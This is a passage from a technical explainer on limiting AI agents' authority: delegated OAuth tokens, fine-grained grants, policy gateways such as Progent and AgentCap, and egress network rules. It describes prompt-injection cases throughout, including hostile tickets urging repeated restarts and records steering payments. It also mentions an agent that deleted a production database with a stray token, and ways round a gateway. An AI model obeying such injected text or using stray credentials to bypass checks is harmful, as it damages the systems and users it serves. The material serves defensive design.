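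Some products forward tokens anyway. Apollo GraphQL's *Limitations* acknowledges that the company's MCP server does so, partly because many customers' APIs need the user's identity to decide which data to return. A tool server that called every API under its own name would not meet this reasonable need, but the server can meet it without forwarding tokens by obtaining a new token that carries the user's identity.

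A user's consent can also authorise the wrong program. Some tool servers connect all their clients to an outside service under a single fixed identity. Once Maria approves that identity, the outside service may leave a cookie in her browser and skip the consent screen next time. An attacker can register their own program with the tool server and send Maria a link. When she clicks it, the outside service skips the consent screen because of the cookie, and the login code goes to the attacker, who can then act as Maria. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires such tool servers to ask for Maria's consent to each client separately before they contact the outside service.

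### Whose authority the agent uses

The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes between impersonation and delegation, and mentions a program acting for itself as a separate case.

| | Agent impersonates Maria | Agent acts on Maria's behalf | Agent acts for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the token names | Maria | Maria and the agent | The agent |
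| Upper limit on what it can do | Maria's permissions | Maria's permissions, less anything the API denies to the agent | The agent's own permissions |
| What the log shows | Maria restarted checkout | The agent restarted checkout for Maria | The agent restarted checkout |
| Where it fits | Old systems that recognise only people | Tasks that a person starts | Scheduled jobs |

Impersonation can be limited by making the token narrow in scope, short-lived or valid only once. Its main defect is that nobody can later tell Maria's actions from the agent's. If the Financial Times is right that Amazon treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer using it, the arrangement was close to impersonation with few limits.

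An agent that acts for itself has a clear identity, but it can become a confused deputy for the company's own staff. Suppose an intern who isn't allowed to restart anything asks `release-helper` for a restart. The control API checks only the agent's permissions, so it allows the restart. With delegation, the request also identifies the intern, so the API can refuse it.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend the consent sequence above when a person delegates authority to an agent. When an agent acts for itself, they suggest that it use its own short-lived credentials to prove its identity to the authorisation server and receive a token without anyone present. This suits the nightly snapshot clean-up, which runs when nobody is available to approve it.

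### A token that names both user and agent

The tool server exchanges Maria's token for a new one so that it can act on her behalf without forwarding hers. It sends the authorisation server Maria's token, a second token that identifies the tool server, the name of the target API and the scope it needs. The authorisation server checks these and issues the new token if its policy allows. Without the second token, the exchange could only result in impersonation.

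The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "auth.shop.example",
  "aud": "control-api.shop.example",
  "sub": "maria@shop.example",
  "scope": "service:restart",
  "exp": 1796119500,
  "act": {
    "sub": "ops-tool-server",
    "act": {
      "sub": "release-helper"
    }
  }
}
```

The first two fields name the server that issued the token and the API that may accept it. The subject, `sub`, is Maria. The expiry time, given in seconds since the start of 1970, is 10:05 UTC on 1 December 2026. The outer `act` field names the tool server, which is the program using the token now, and the `act` field nested inside it names the agent, which came before.

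Kasselman and colleagues want audit records to include at least the agent, the user, the resource, the action, the decision, the time and an identifier that links related requests. With this token, the control API could log that at 10:02 the operations tool server, called by `release-helper` for Maria, asked to restart checkout in staging, and that the API allowed it. This is a far better record than the shared maintenance token made possible, but it does not show whether Maria asked for the restart or the agent decided on it after reading a support ticket.

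Under the standard, an API must decide whether to allow a call based only on the user and the current actor, and must treat the earlier actors in the nested names as information. The control API therefore can't enforce a rule that `release-helper` may never touch production, because the current actor is the tool server by the time the request arrives. The shop has to enforce such a rule earlier, either in the tool server or in the authorisation server when it issues the token. The standard's `may_act` field can help with this, since it lets Maria's original token name who is allowed to act for her.

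Systems also differ in where they record the agent. Ordinary OAuth access tokens usually put it in a field called `client_id`. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft by an independent author, that existing standards do not define a consistent way to represent delegation relationships across different kinds of token. An investigator combining logs from three providers may find the agent's name in only two of them.

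A token exchange is simple if one authorisation server covers both the tool server and the API. If the API belongs to a cloud provider with its own authorisation server, the shop's authorisation server first issues a signed grant, which the tool server exchanges at the provider's server for a token. This works only if the provider trusts the shop's server.

### Delegating a single restart

The token above still allows too much. The scope `service:restart` covers every service that Maria can restart, including checkout in production. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, also known as RFC 9396, address this problem. They consider scopes adequate for a request such as reading someone's profile, but not for one such as transferring 45 euros to a particular merchant. Their standard lets a client describe the permission it wants in a structured form:

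```json
{
  "type": "service_control",
  "actions": ["restart"],
  "identifier": "staging/checkout"
}
```

The consent page can now ask Maria whether `release-helper` may restart checkout in staging. If she agrees, the authorisation server attaches the description to the token. Suppose the token lasts five minutes and the agent tries several calls:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| Restart checkout in staging | Allowed |
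| Restart checkout in production | Refused, because the identifier differs |
| Delete checkout in staging | Refused, because the action differs |
| Use the token with the meeting-notes tool | Refused, because the audience differs |
| Restart checkout in staging again a minute later | Allowed |

The control API should allow a call only if the grant covers it and Maria could make it herself, so that her administrator rights do not widen the grant. Checking only her role would let the agent delete production, and checking only the grant would let it continue after Maria had lost her own access. When the tool server exchanges the old token for a new one, the authorisation server must also copy the restriction into the new token, or the limit will be lost.

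If the agent does not know the service's exact name, it can request permission to restart one service and let Maria choose which on the consent page. The authorisation server then adds her choice to the grant. Lodderstedt and colleagues give the example of an app that asks to read a medical record without knowing its number.

A careless request can grant more permissions than anyone intended, because a single description grants every combination of the values in it. Suppose an agent needs to restart services in staging and read logs in production. If it lists both actions and both environments in one description, it receives four permissions, including permission to restart services in production. Two separate descriptions would grant only the two it needs. Token exchange combines values in the same way, so a request for three scopes at four services covers twelve scope-service pairs.

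Each provider that supports Rich Authorization Requests also has to define what its descriptions can contain and then enforce them. There is no standard way to tell whether one description allows less than another, so every authorisation server needs its own rules for comparing them. Clients have difficulty finding out what a provider supports. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from a bank employee, proposes that providers publish this information so that clients and providers no longer have to agree on it separately.

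MCP's core authorisation rules use scopes and do not list the standard among those they build on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes the scopes in MCP and a similar protocol for communication between agents as coarse-grained. A company can define a narrow scope for one restart, but it would need a separate scope for every combination of action and service, which means 1,000 scopes for 5 actions and 200 services.

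The standard would have helped PocketOS only if Railway had adopted it. Crane could then have approved a grant to change the domains of one service. Without Railway's support, he could not have created such a grant, just as he could not create an ordinary token limited to domains.

### Transaction tokens for chains of services

Restarting a service may involve several programs inside the control API. One moves traffic away from the service, another stops it and a third starts it again. If these programs pass the access token along, each can do everything the token allows, and any of them may write the token to a log or crash report. An attacker who finds it there could use it to send a new request with different details.

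Kasselman and colleagues recommend Transaction Tokens for passing a request between internal programs. The control API exchanges the access token for a new one that describes the request, including who made it, where it came from, its details and a unique identifier. The internal programs pass on only the new token. It cannot serve as an access token, and it does not work for another transaction or for the same one with altered details. If someone stole it from the program that moves traffic, they could not use it to delete the service. If an internal program needs to call an outside service, it can exchange the transaction token for an access token valid there.

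As with signed requests, the programs in the chain would still carry out a permitted restart of the wrong service.

### Permissions that accumulate and outlast the task

MCP lets an agent begin with few permissions and request more later. When a token lacks a necessary scope, the tool server identifies the missing scope in its response, and the client starts a new consent request. This request should include the new scope and all those the client requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs.

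Each request for more permissions makes sense, but the agent's total set of permissions only grows. For example, an agent might read logs on Monday, restart a service on Tuesday and delete an old one on Wednesday. On Thursday it only has to read logs, but its token may still let it restart and delete services. A client could make a new, smaller request for each task, but the rules do not require it to. Access tokens expire, which limits the problem, but a refresh token can keep renewing the whole set of permissions.

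Withdrawing permission is harder when one token has been exchanged for others. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange is a single event that does not tightly link the old token to the new one. Cancelling the old token does not necessarily cancel the new one, and the company that builds the system decides whether to link them further.

Suppose every token lasts an hour and each exchange starts a new hour. Maria approves the restart at 10:00. The tool server exchanges her token at 10:59 for one that lasts until 11:59, and the control API exchanges that token at 11:58 for one that lasts until 12:58. If Maria withdraws her approval at 11:00, a token based on it could still work almost two hours later. A chain of *n* tokens that each last an hour can extend one approval to nearly *n* hours. The authorisation server can avoid this by never letting a new token expire later than the one it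 came from, or by making exchanged tokens very short-lived. In the standard's example, the exchanged token lasts one minute.

An API can also check each incoming token with the authorisation server. This adds a call to every request, and it stops the later tokens only if the authorisation server has recorded which approval they came from. Alternatively, the authorisation server can send a notice when it withdraws access. Kasselman and colleagues say that recipients must stop using cancelled tokens without undue delay, but they make subscribing to the notices optional.

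Chains of agents are harder still, because they can branch. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent working for another agent may carry on after the other has changed its plan. They describe VERA, a research system that treats delegations as a network and lets a company revoke any single delegation. An agent that several people use keeps its access as long as one independent route of delegation remains. If Maria and her colleague Tom have both authorised `release-helper`, it can still restart checkout after Maria withdraws her authorisation, because Tom has not withdrawn his. That is the right result for Tom, but Maria may believe she has stopped the agent.

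### Valid tokens used for the wrong purpose

Somebody has to turn Maria's instruction into a list of permissions. "Restart checkout in staging" is easy to translate, but "Find out why checkout is slow and fix it" might require reading logs, changing settings or moving a database. Kasselman and colleagues expect this translation to happen before the agent asks for access, but they treat the method as outside the scope of their draft.

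Researchers have tried to automate the selection of an agent's permissions. Among the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, one issues tokens whose scopes match the meaning of the task, and another, MiniScope, selects the permissions that the agent's proposed plan requires. Some related systems use cryptography to ensure that an agent can pass on only permissions it already has. That guarantee does not cover the first selection, so if a model mistakenly includes deletion, the agent has valid permission to delete.

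An agent with well-chosen permissions can still misuse them. A hostile support ticket might contain an instruction for `release-helper` to restart checkout every ten seconds. Maria's five-minute token would permit thirty restarts, because its description specifies an action and a service but doesn't limit how often or why the agent can act. The shop's systems would need to keep a record of each restart to refuse further ones. The harm would be limited to one staging service, which is much less than what happened to PocketOS.

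## How each API call can be checked against a policy

Maria's token confined the agent to one service because the shop's control API could enforce that limit. Railway's API could not, but a company in Crane's position can add the limit itself by putting a checking program between the agent and the API. Only that program holds the Railway token. It compares each call the agent proposes with a written policy and forwards only the calls the policy allows. If the policy had allowed only domain changes, the program would have refused `volumeDelete`.

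Researchers have built several programs of this kind, including three that take different approaches. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about the tool an agent calls and the arguments, or values, it passes to that tool. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) uses rules about the resource that the call affects. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires the agent to obtain a signed permission before each call.

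### Rules about tools, resources and capabilities

A Progent rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that match. For example, a rule can allow `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is `alice`. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, it then sends the agent an error message with the reason, so the agent can try another way to finish the task. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request, and a company can add fixed rules that the model's rules cannot override.

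AC4A defines a permission as a resource paired with an action. Resources form a tree, so permission to read `Year(2026)::Month(June)` in a calendar covers every day in June. The user grants permissions on a dashboard, and the application's developer supplies a function that works out which permissions each API call needs. AC4A allows a call only if the granted permissions cover everything the call needs. The same permissions apply when an agent uses a website, where AC4A covers the forbidden parts of the page with dark boxes before the agent sees it.

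In AgentCap, the developer writes a policy listing the capabilities an agent may request. A capability is a signed token for a particular action on a particular resource. The developer also marks which data the agent may rely on when filling in sensitive arguments.

| | Progent | AC4A | AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rule covers | A tool and its arguments | A resource and an action | A capability and the conditions for issuing it |
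| Who writes it | A model, with optional fixed rules from people | The user, or a model whose draft the user reviews | The developer |
| Where the check happens | Between the agent and its tools | At the API call, or on the web page before the agent sees it | At a policy engine, then at a gateway in front of the tools |
| What the company has to trust | The user's request and whoever approves wider rules | The developer's mapping from calls to resources | The policy, the data labels, the signing keys and the checking software |

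All of these systems treat the agent's model as untrusted and make the final comparison with ordinary code, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

### One policy and three calls

Suppose the shop wants an agent to restart services in staging and never to delete anything in production. In a simple notation, the policy could be:

```text
allow   restart   staging/*
forbid  delete    production/*
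deny everything else
```

The asterisk stands for any name. The agent proposes three calls:

| Call | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Restart `staging/checkout`, which has frozen | Allowed | The service works again |
| Delete `production/orders-db` | Denied | None |
| Restart `staging/import`, nine hours into a ten-hour trial of a data migration | Allowed | The trial has to start again |

The last line of the policy would have blocked the deletion even without the explicit prohibition above it. The prohibition matters if somebody later adds a broad rule such as `allow * production/*` during an emergency. Of the three systems, only Progent can explicitly forbid a single call. In AC4A and AgentCap, the shop would prevent deletions by not granting the agent that permission, and a later grant could undo that.

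The restart of `staging/import` was harmful but broke no rule. The shop could allow restarts only when no job is running, but somebody would have to think of that condition beforehand, and the checking program would need a reliable way to find out whether a job was running.

### How AgentCap issues and checks a capability

In AgentCap's own policy language, the shop's rule for restarts might look like this:

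```text
grant restart_staging_service {
  action: write
  resource: "staging/services"
  intent: [restore_service]
  trust: >= 0.5
  requires: [get_service_status]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [service]
}
```

When the agent proposes a restart, a program called the wrapper sends the request to the policy engine. The engine issues a capability only if all of these conditions hold:

1. AgentCap has not locked the agent out for earlier behaviour.
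2. The requested capability exists in the policy.
3. The sensitive arguments, here the service's name, come from a trusted source.
4. The agent has declared a purpose that the policy lists.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds the capabilities that this one requires, in the same session.
7. The new capability would not complete a forbidden combination with others the agent holds.

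The engine then signs a token that binds:

- the token's own identifier
- the agent and the session
- the action and the resource
- the declared purpose
- the agent's trust score at the time
- the times of issue and expiry
- the number of calls it is good for
- the required capabilities and forbidden combinations
- the entry in the audit log that records the decision

In the second stage, the agent presents the token with its call. The gateway checks that the token has a valid signature, has not expired or been revoked, and has calls remaining. It also checks that the agent, action and resource match those the token was issued for, and passes the call to the tool only if every check succeeds. Under the shop's rule, the token works once and expires after 30 seconds.

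AgentCap checks the service's name before it issues the token, but the token has no field for that name, so the shop depends on the wrapper to send the same name to the gateway. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao treat the wrapper as trusted, which is reasonable only if the agent cannot alter it.

Checking where arguments come from matters most against prompt injection. In the paper's banking example, an agent reads a transaction record containing an attacker's instruction to send money. The declared purpose, paying a bill, is on the list. But the recipient's account number appears only in the record, which the policy labels untrusted, so AgentCap refuses the payment. If the user had also named that recipient in the request, the payment would go through.

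This is harder to apply to an agent that repairs servers. If the agent is asked to restart whatever has frozen, it has to get the service's name from a monitoring tool. The shop would need to trust the list of services the tool returns but not the text of error messages, which can include words a customer typed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an attack of this sort, in which crafted requests left misleading monitoring data that steered agents into compromising their own server clusters.

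The trust score adds a separate limit. It starts at 0.8, and each refusal or suspicious result cuts it by 30%. After three, the score is about 0.27 and AgentCap locks the agent out. Each normal result closes only 1% of the gap to a perfect score. The paper's sample banking rule requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so one refusal would lower the starting score to 0.56 and the agent would need 79 normal results before it could make another payment. These restrictions are a sensible response to an attack, but an attacker who could provoke three refusals could also take the shop's repair agent out of service during an outage.

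### What the experiments measured

Progent and AgentCap were both tested on benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work, and 949 attacked versions of them. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten kinds of agent.

| System and agent model | Benchmark | Successful attacks, without and with the system | User tasks completed under attack, without and with |
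|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little or no loss reported |
| Progent, GPT-4o | ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | Little or no loss reported |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | InjecAgent | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

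Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A only on a game of noughts and crosses and on a flight booking that involves Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. In the booking, an agent with permission to read June's calendar could not read July's or add an event in June. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often it would stop an attack or interfere with legitimate tasks.

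Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent themselves, and it did worse than in Shi and colleagues' tests. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed 79 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks with no protection, 76 with AgentCap and 66 with Progent. They explain that Progent's rules often allowed only the argument values the model had anticipated, so legitimate calls with other values were blocked. More attacks succeeded against Progent than against AgentCap, so Progent's attack success rate with GPT-4o must have been above 5.1%, compared with the 1.0% that Shi and colleagues report. Part of the gap probably comes from two travel attacks that Shi and colleagues left out and the rerun included. These attacks push the agent towards one legitimate hotel over another, which a rule about permissions is unlikely to detect. However, this comparison comes from AgentCap's developers, and Shi and colleagues did not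 test AgentCap.

AgentCap's results also depend on favourable conditions. Its developers wrote each policy after reading the benchmark's tools and task descriptions, then froze it before the test, but a shop cannot list in advance everything its staff will ask for. The developers ran each condition only once and used the benchmarks' own attack texts, which were not written to get past AgentCap. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, tested attacks aimed at Progent, including text urging the model to allow every tool, and these raised the attack success rate only slightly.

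AgentDojo is also limited as evidence about production systems because its tasks involve no servers, databases or deployments. The attack percentages in the table also cover only actions caused by an attacker, whereas PocketOS lost its database to an agent's own mistake. A rule that forbids deletion would stop a deletion in either case, but the percentages give little indication of how often the rules would allow an agent's mistakes.

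Checking a call adds little delay where anyone has measured it. AgentCap took a median of 67 microseconds to issue a capability and 80 to verify one, or about 0.03 seconds over 200 calls. If the policy engine runs on another machine, each trip across the network will take longer than the check. Shi and colleagues give no figure for Progent's delay. Progent should also compare a call with its rules quickly, but it needs a language model to draft the rules and revise them as the agent works, which could add seconds to a task.

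### What agent frameworks check by default

Most developers build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made code that passes text to the model and runs the tools it picks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three such products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the agent toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the agent may use a tool with the specific values the model has supplied.

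LangChain, for example, looks up the tool the model has named, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. The check requires an account number to be text and an amount to be a number, but it accepts any account and any amount. Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that called for changing a shop's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change in a mock payment system. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the kinds of action an agent can take, but it passes on whatever amount, currency and customer the model chooses.

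Shah and Kathrotia of Google cite this audit in their paper on multi-step agents as evidence that default settings lag behind research. The finding concerns defaults, and Mellafe Zuvic does not claim a security flaw in any of the products. Developers can add a check, and Shi and colleagues provide a component that does this in LangChain with a few lines of code. The audit covered specific versions of the public code and left out Stripe's own servers, which may apply further checks. Mellafe Zuvic also has a remedy to promote, a free program called ScopeGate, which refused the same payout change.

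Whether the missing check matters depends on how often models propose such calls. Mellafe Zuvic separately tested 27 models. Cheaper models of the kind companies use for high-volume work attempted the attacker's action in 60% of cases on average, compared with 19% for the most capable models. A company that switches its agent to a cheaper model may therefore need the check more.

The check can also contain mistakes. An early version of ScopeGate refused any refund above a set ceiling, but it allowed a refund of NaN ("not a number"), a special value computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is greater than a number comes out false, so the refund did not count as above the ceiling. The corrected version allows an amount only if it is an ordinary number between zero and the ceiling.

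### Rules that a model drafts

Writing a policy by hand for every task would take more time than many tasks save, so Progent uses a model to write them. The model bases the first rules only on the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have tampered with. These rules are often too narrow. In the paper's example, a user tells the agent to follow the instructions in Alice's latest email, and the first rules allow only a search for that email. The instructions are to summarise recent messages and post the summary to Slack, so the agent needs three more tools.

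The model can propose new rules at this point, but it may already have read an attacker's text. Progent therefore passes each proposal to a solver, a program that can prove whether a logical statement holds for every possible value. The solver determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If not, Progent adopts them automatically. Otherwise, somebody or something has to approve the change. For example, limiting Slack messages to `alice` needs no approval, but adding a tool that sends email does.

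In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates widened the rules. Shi and colleagues compared several ways of handling them:

- With no updates at all, 2.5% of attacks succeeded.
- With automatic approval of every update, the figure was 1.0%.
- With automatic refusal of every wider rule, it was slightly lower still.
- With a careful person reviewing the first rules and each wider one, it was zero.

The solver can prove that a change would widen the rules, but not that the task justifies the change. It also has no earlier rules to compare the first set with, so if the model carelessly includes deletion in that set, the agent is allowed to delete. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make errors when they write its rules by hand, and because hostile text in a tool's result may lead the update step to loosen them. The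 second criticism seems to describe an earlier version. In the current version, hostile text can still produce a proposal to loosen the rules, but the proposal takes effect only if the approver accepts it.

Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy should come from a model, not even a draft written in advance, because an injection that can corrupt the call can also corrupt the rule meant to stop it. This argument is persuasive for rules drafted while the agent works, but less so for a draft that a model writes from the company's own instructions and an engineer then reads and approves.

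People also write faulty policies. Some attacks got past AgentCap's hand-written policies by using arguments nobody had marked as sensitive, and others by using data nobody had labelled. AgentCap includes a program that checks a whole policy before use. In a sample customer service policy, it found two contradictory rules that prevented any agent from ever getting permission to delete a customer. This mistake was safe because it blocked too much. Agents cannot work around a rule like that, though an engineer in a hurry may remove it.

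### Whether an agent's purpose should count

A rule about actions and resources treats restarting `staging/import` and restarting `staging/checkout` the same way. Some security vendors therefore argue that a company should also assess what the agent is trying to achieve. Their products infer the agent's purpose from its instructions and recent behaviour, and consider it when granting access. Others hold that access decisions should depend only on fixed rules.

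The argument for judging a call by its purpose is that the same call can be right for one task and wrong for another. Shi and colleagues let fixed rules make the decision, but one of their examples supports this argument: sending an email is legitimate if the user asked the agent to update Alice, but may leak private data if the user only asked for a summary of unread messages. No permanent rule about email gets both cases right. Similarly, a human reviewer would notice that an agent told to cut storage costs has no reason to change a payout account, even if no rule covered payouts.

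The objection to judging a call by its purpose is that the judgement relies on text an attacker can write. If a support ticket claiming that deleting snapshots will cut costs leads the agent to attempt the deletion, it may also lead the judging model to approve it. The judgement can also vary between runs, so a single test doesn't show an engineer what the model will do next time. A fixed rule against deleting `production/orders-db` blocks the call however good the stated reason is.

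Companies on both sides benefit from the position they take. Judging purpose requires a model, access to the customer's prompts and logs, and usually a subscription, whereas anyone can copy a three-line policy. Vendors of purpose-based products therefore gain if customers believe that rules are not enough. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer rule-based access control in their cloud services, and makers of API gateways sell products that can enforce the rules, so these companies gain if customers regard fixed rules as the only real security. Mellafe Zuvic, who gives ScopeGate away, stands to gain reputation more than sales.

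Some designs fall in between. AgentCap makes the agent declare a purpose from a short list, which ties the token to one approved use. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not treat the declaration as true, and a deceived agent can declare whichever purpose gets it the token. Shah and Kathrotia describe designs in which a model extracts a few facts about a request and fixed rules then determine whether it is allowed. This makes the decision easier to audit, though they acknowledge that an attacker can target the model.

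Zhou and Zhang show why restricting answers to a fixed format does not solve that problem. Suppose a system asks some source whether a confidential draft is approved for release, and accepts only "yes" or "no". That one word still determines whether the draft leaves the company, so the source needs the authority to approve the release. For instance, an agent may look up an approved recipient's address in a directory, but a sentence in a retrieved document cannot add a new recipient.

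The most defensible arrangement lets a model's judgement of purpose remove permissions but never add them. If the model classifies a restart as not fitting the task, the gateway refuses it or refers it to a person. If the model approves, the call still needs a rule that allows it. An attacker who fools the model therefore gains nothing beyond what the rules already permit, and a wrong judgement can do no worse than block useful work. The shop might also catch the harmful restart of `staging/import`, provided the model's input showed that a migration was running.

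### Harmless calls that add up to harm

A check on a single call can miss harm caused by several calls together. An agent with permission to read customer records and answer support tickets can leak the records by pasting them into an answer. Deleting one old snapshot may be routine, but an agent that deletes all of them one at a time leaves the shop with no backups.

AgentCap addresses part of this with its forbidden combinations. A policy can forbid an agent to hold permission to read sensitive data and permission to send messages outside the company at the same time. Eight capabilities make 28 possible pairs, and the paper's customer-service policy forbids six of them. But the rules work only on pairs. If three capabilities are dangerous only when an agent holds all three, the policy has to forbid every pair among them and will block some harmless work. The rules also cover only permissions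 held at the same time, but records an agent has read may stay in its context after its permission to read them has expired.

Repeated calls need a separate limit. AgentCap can make a capability valid for one call, but its policy language has no field for how many capabilities an agent may request in a day, so the agent that restarted checkout every ten seconds could request a new one each time. Shah and Kathrotia describe a similar problem with approvals. When an agent retries a task or resumes after a crash, the system may issue a new single-use token under the same approval, and the action runs twice. To prevent this, the service that issues the tokens has to keep its own count of how often it has used each approval.

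Zhou and Zhang add the case of several agents sharing one limit. A user allows the purchase of one item, and the main agent passes the job to two helpers, each with permission to buy one. Each helper stays within its limit, but the user gets two items. The system can avoid this by reserving the purchase for one helper before it acts, checking the limit and making the reservation in a single step so that the two helpers cannot both claim it. Retries are harder to handle with agents than with ordinary programs. A script repeats the same request with the same identifier, which lets the seller recognise the duplicate, but an agent whose request has timed out may change the wording, split the order or try another shop.

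### When the label does not match the effect

A rule about production can be applied only if something identifies which resources belong to production. The request that destroyed PocketOS's data did not include the volume's environment, so a rule forbidding deletion in `production/*` could not have applied to it until a program looked up that environment.

AC4A makes the application's developer responsible for the lookup, and Sharma and Grossman consider errors in this mapping the system's most significant practical limitation. Their sample code for a calendar shows how easily such an error could arise. It sorts API calls by words in their names. Calls with "reserve", "create" or "add" in their names need permission to create, those with "update", "edit" or "modify" need permission to write, and all others need only permission to read. If the calendar later gained a call named `delete_event`,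 an agent with read access could use it. A rule that looked for "delete" would catch that call but miss Railway's "wipe".

AC4A treats unlabelled parts of a web page as harmless and shows them to the agent. That keeps most pages usable, but a redesign that renames a button could remove its protection without anyone noticing. For API calls, Sharma and Grossman suggest requiring broad permissions for anything unlabelled, which is the safer default.

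Labels can also get lost between one program and the next. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that permits sending mail but doesn't restrict the recipient, so the mail service would also accept a message to Bob. Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool come with a contract listing everything it may read, change or send, so that a program can compare these effects with the policy before the tool runs. Someone would have to update the contract whenever the tool changed.

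No contract could be precise for the tool that passes requests to Railway's own agent, because the tool's argument is an ordinary sentence. A rule that searched for forbidden words would miss "get rid of the old volume" and might block "do not delete anything". A company can allow or forbid the whole tool, but any check on what it does has to happen inside Railway.

### Paths around the gateway

All three systems can check only the calls that reach them. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker cannot bypass the gateway. Progent can run as a separate program that intercepts an agent's traffic to outside tools, so a company can protect an agent without changing its code. But Shi and colleagues warn that this setup misses tools built into the agent. To cover those, a developer has to build Progent into the agent.

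A coding agent's most powerful built-in tool is usually the one that runs commands. PocketOS's agent used it to call Railway, so a policy that governed only Railway's official tools would have missed the deletion. A policy that also covered the command tool would have received the request as one long piece of text, and the same request can be written in many ways. The agent could also save the request as a script, and the command that runs the script would contain nothing about Railway.

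A gateway protects production only if the agent has no other working credential and no other route to the API. Keeping the real token inside the gateway helps, but the agent could still use another token left in a file. To make such a token useless, the company also has to control where the agent's machine can connect.

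## What network rules can and cannot stop

PocketOS's agent could use a stray token because its machine could connect directly to Railway's API. A company can force all outgoing traffic through an egress proxy, which can block some calls whatever credential the agent has found.

Suppose the shop hosts its websites with Railway and runs an agent to manage their domains, which is the job Crane created his token for. The agent runs in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed together to run programs. Each machine is a node, and each program runs in a pod, a small unit with its own network address. The egress proxy runs in its own pod.

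### Closing the other routes

By default, a pod can connect to anything. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* describes the built-in way to restrict this, a NetworkPolicy, which works with IP addresses, ports and groups of pods. The shop's policy might be:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-egress
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: domain-agent
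  policyTypes:
    - Egress
  egress:
    - to:
        - podSelector:
            matchLabels:
              app: egress-proxy
      ports:
        - protocol: TCP
          port: 3128
```

Pods labelled `domain-agent` can now open connections only to pods labelled `egress-proxy`, on port 3128. This also cuts the agent off from DNS, the system that translates domain names into IP addresses. The agent does not need DNS if it has the proxy's IP address, because the proxy looks up outside names itself. The policy blocks other connections rather than redirecting them, so a direct connection to Railway fails and the shop has to configure the agent's software to use the proxy.

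The policy has no effect unless the cluster has a network plugin that enforces it. Without one, Kubernetes accepts the file and the agent can still connect anywhere. The shop should therefore try a forbidden connection from inside the pod before relying on the policy.

Some gaps remain even with a good plugin. If the agent's pod starts before the plugin processes the policy, the pod may run unprotected for a while. The pod can always reach services on its own node, and most plugins ignore these policies for pods that share their node's network. As of version 1.36, a NetworkPolicy could not log blocked connections, so the shop might never learn that its agent tried to reach Railway directly.

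Each policy can also only add permissions to those the others grant. If a colleague adds a policy that lets every pod connect everywhere, the narrow one no longer restricts anything. Cilium, a widely used network plugin, has its own policy format with deny rules that override any permission.

During an incident, an engineer might add a network policy to cut off a misbehaving agent. Whether this closes the agent's existing connections depends on the network plugin, so deleting the agent's pod is more reliable.

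### One deletion at four levels

With the other routes closed, everything depends on what the proxy can read and which rules it applies. The request that Abdelwahab published was a POST, the HTTP method for submitting data, to `https://backboard.railway.app/graphql/v2`. The token was in a header and `volumeDelete` was in the body. A legitimate domain change would have looked like this beside it:

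| What a rule can match | In the deletion | In a domain change | Narrowest rule that lets the agent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and port | Railway's IP address, port 443 | The same | Allow this address |
| Domain name | `backboard.railway.app` | The same | Allow this domain |
| HTTP method and path | POST `/graphql/v2` | The same | Allow POST to this path |
| Request body | `volumeDelete` and a volume's identifier | A domain operation and its details | Allow only domain operations |

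The first three rules allow the deletion because any rule at those levels that blocked it would also block the agent's ordinary work.

Rules based on IP addresses take the least computation, since the plugin only compares a few numbers. But outside services change their addresses, and Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* recommends using fixed addresses only as a last resort. A large hosting company may serve thousands of unrelated websites from one address.

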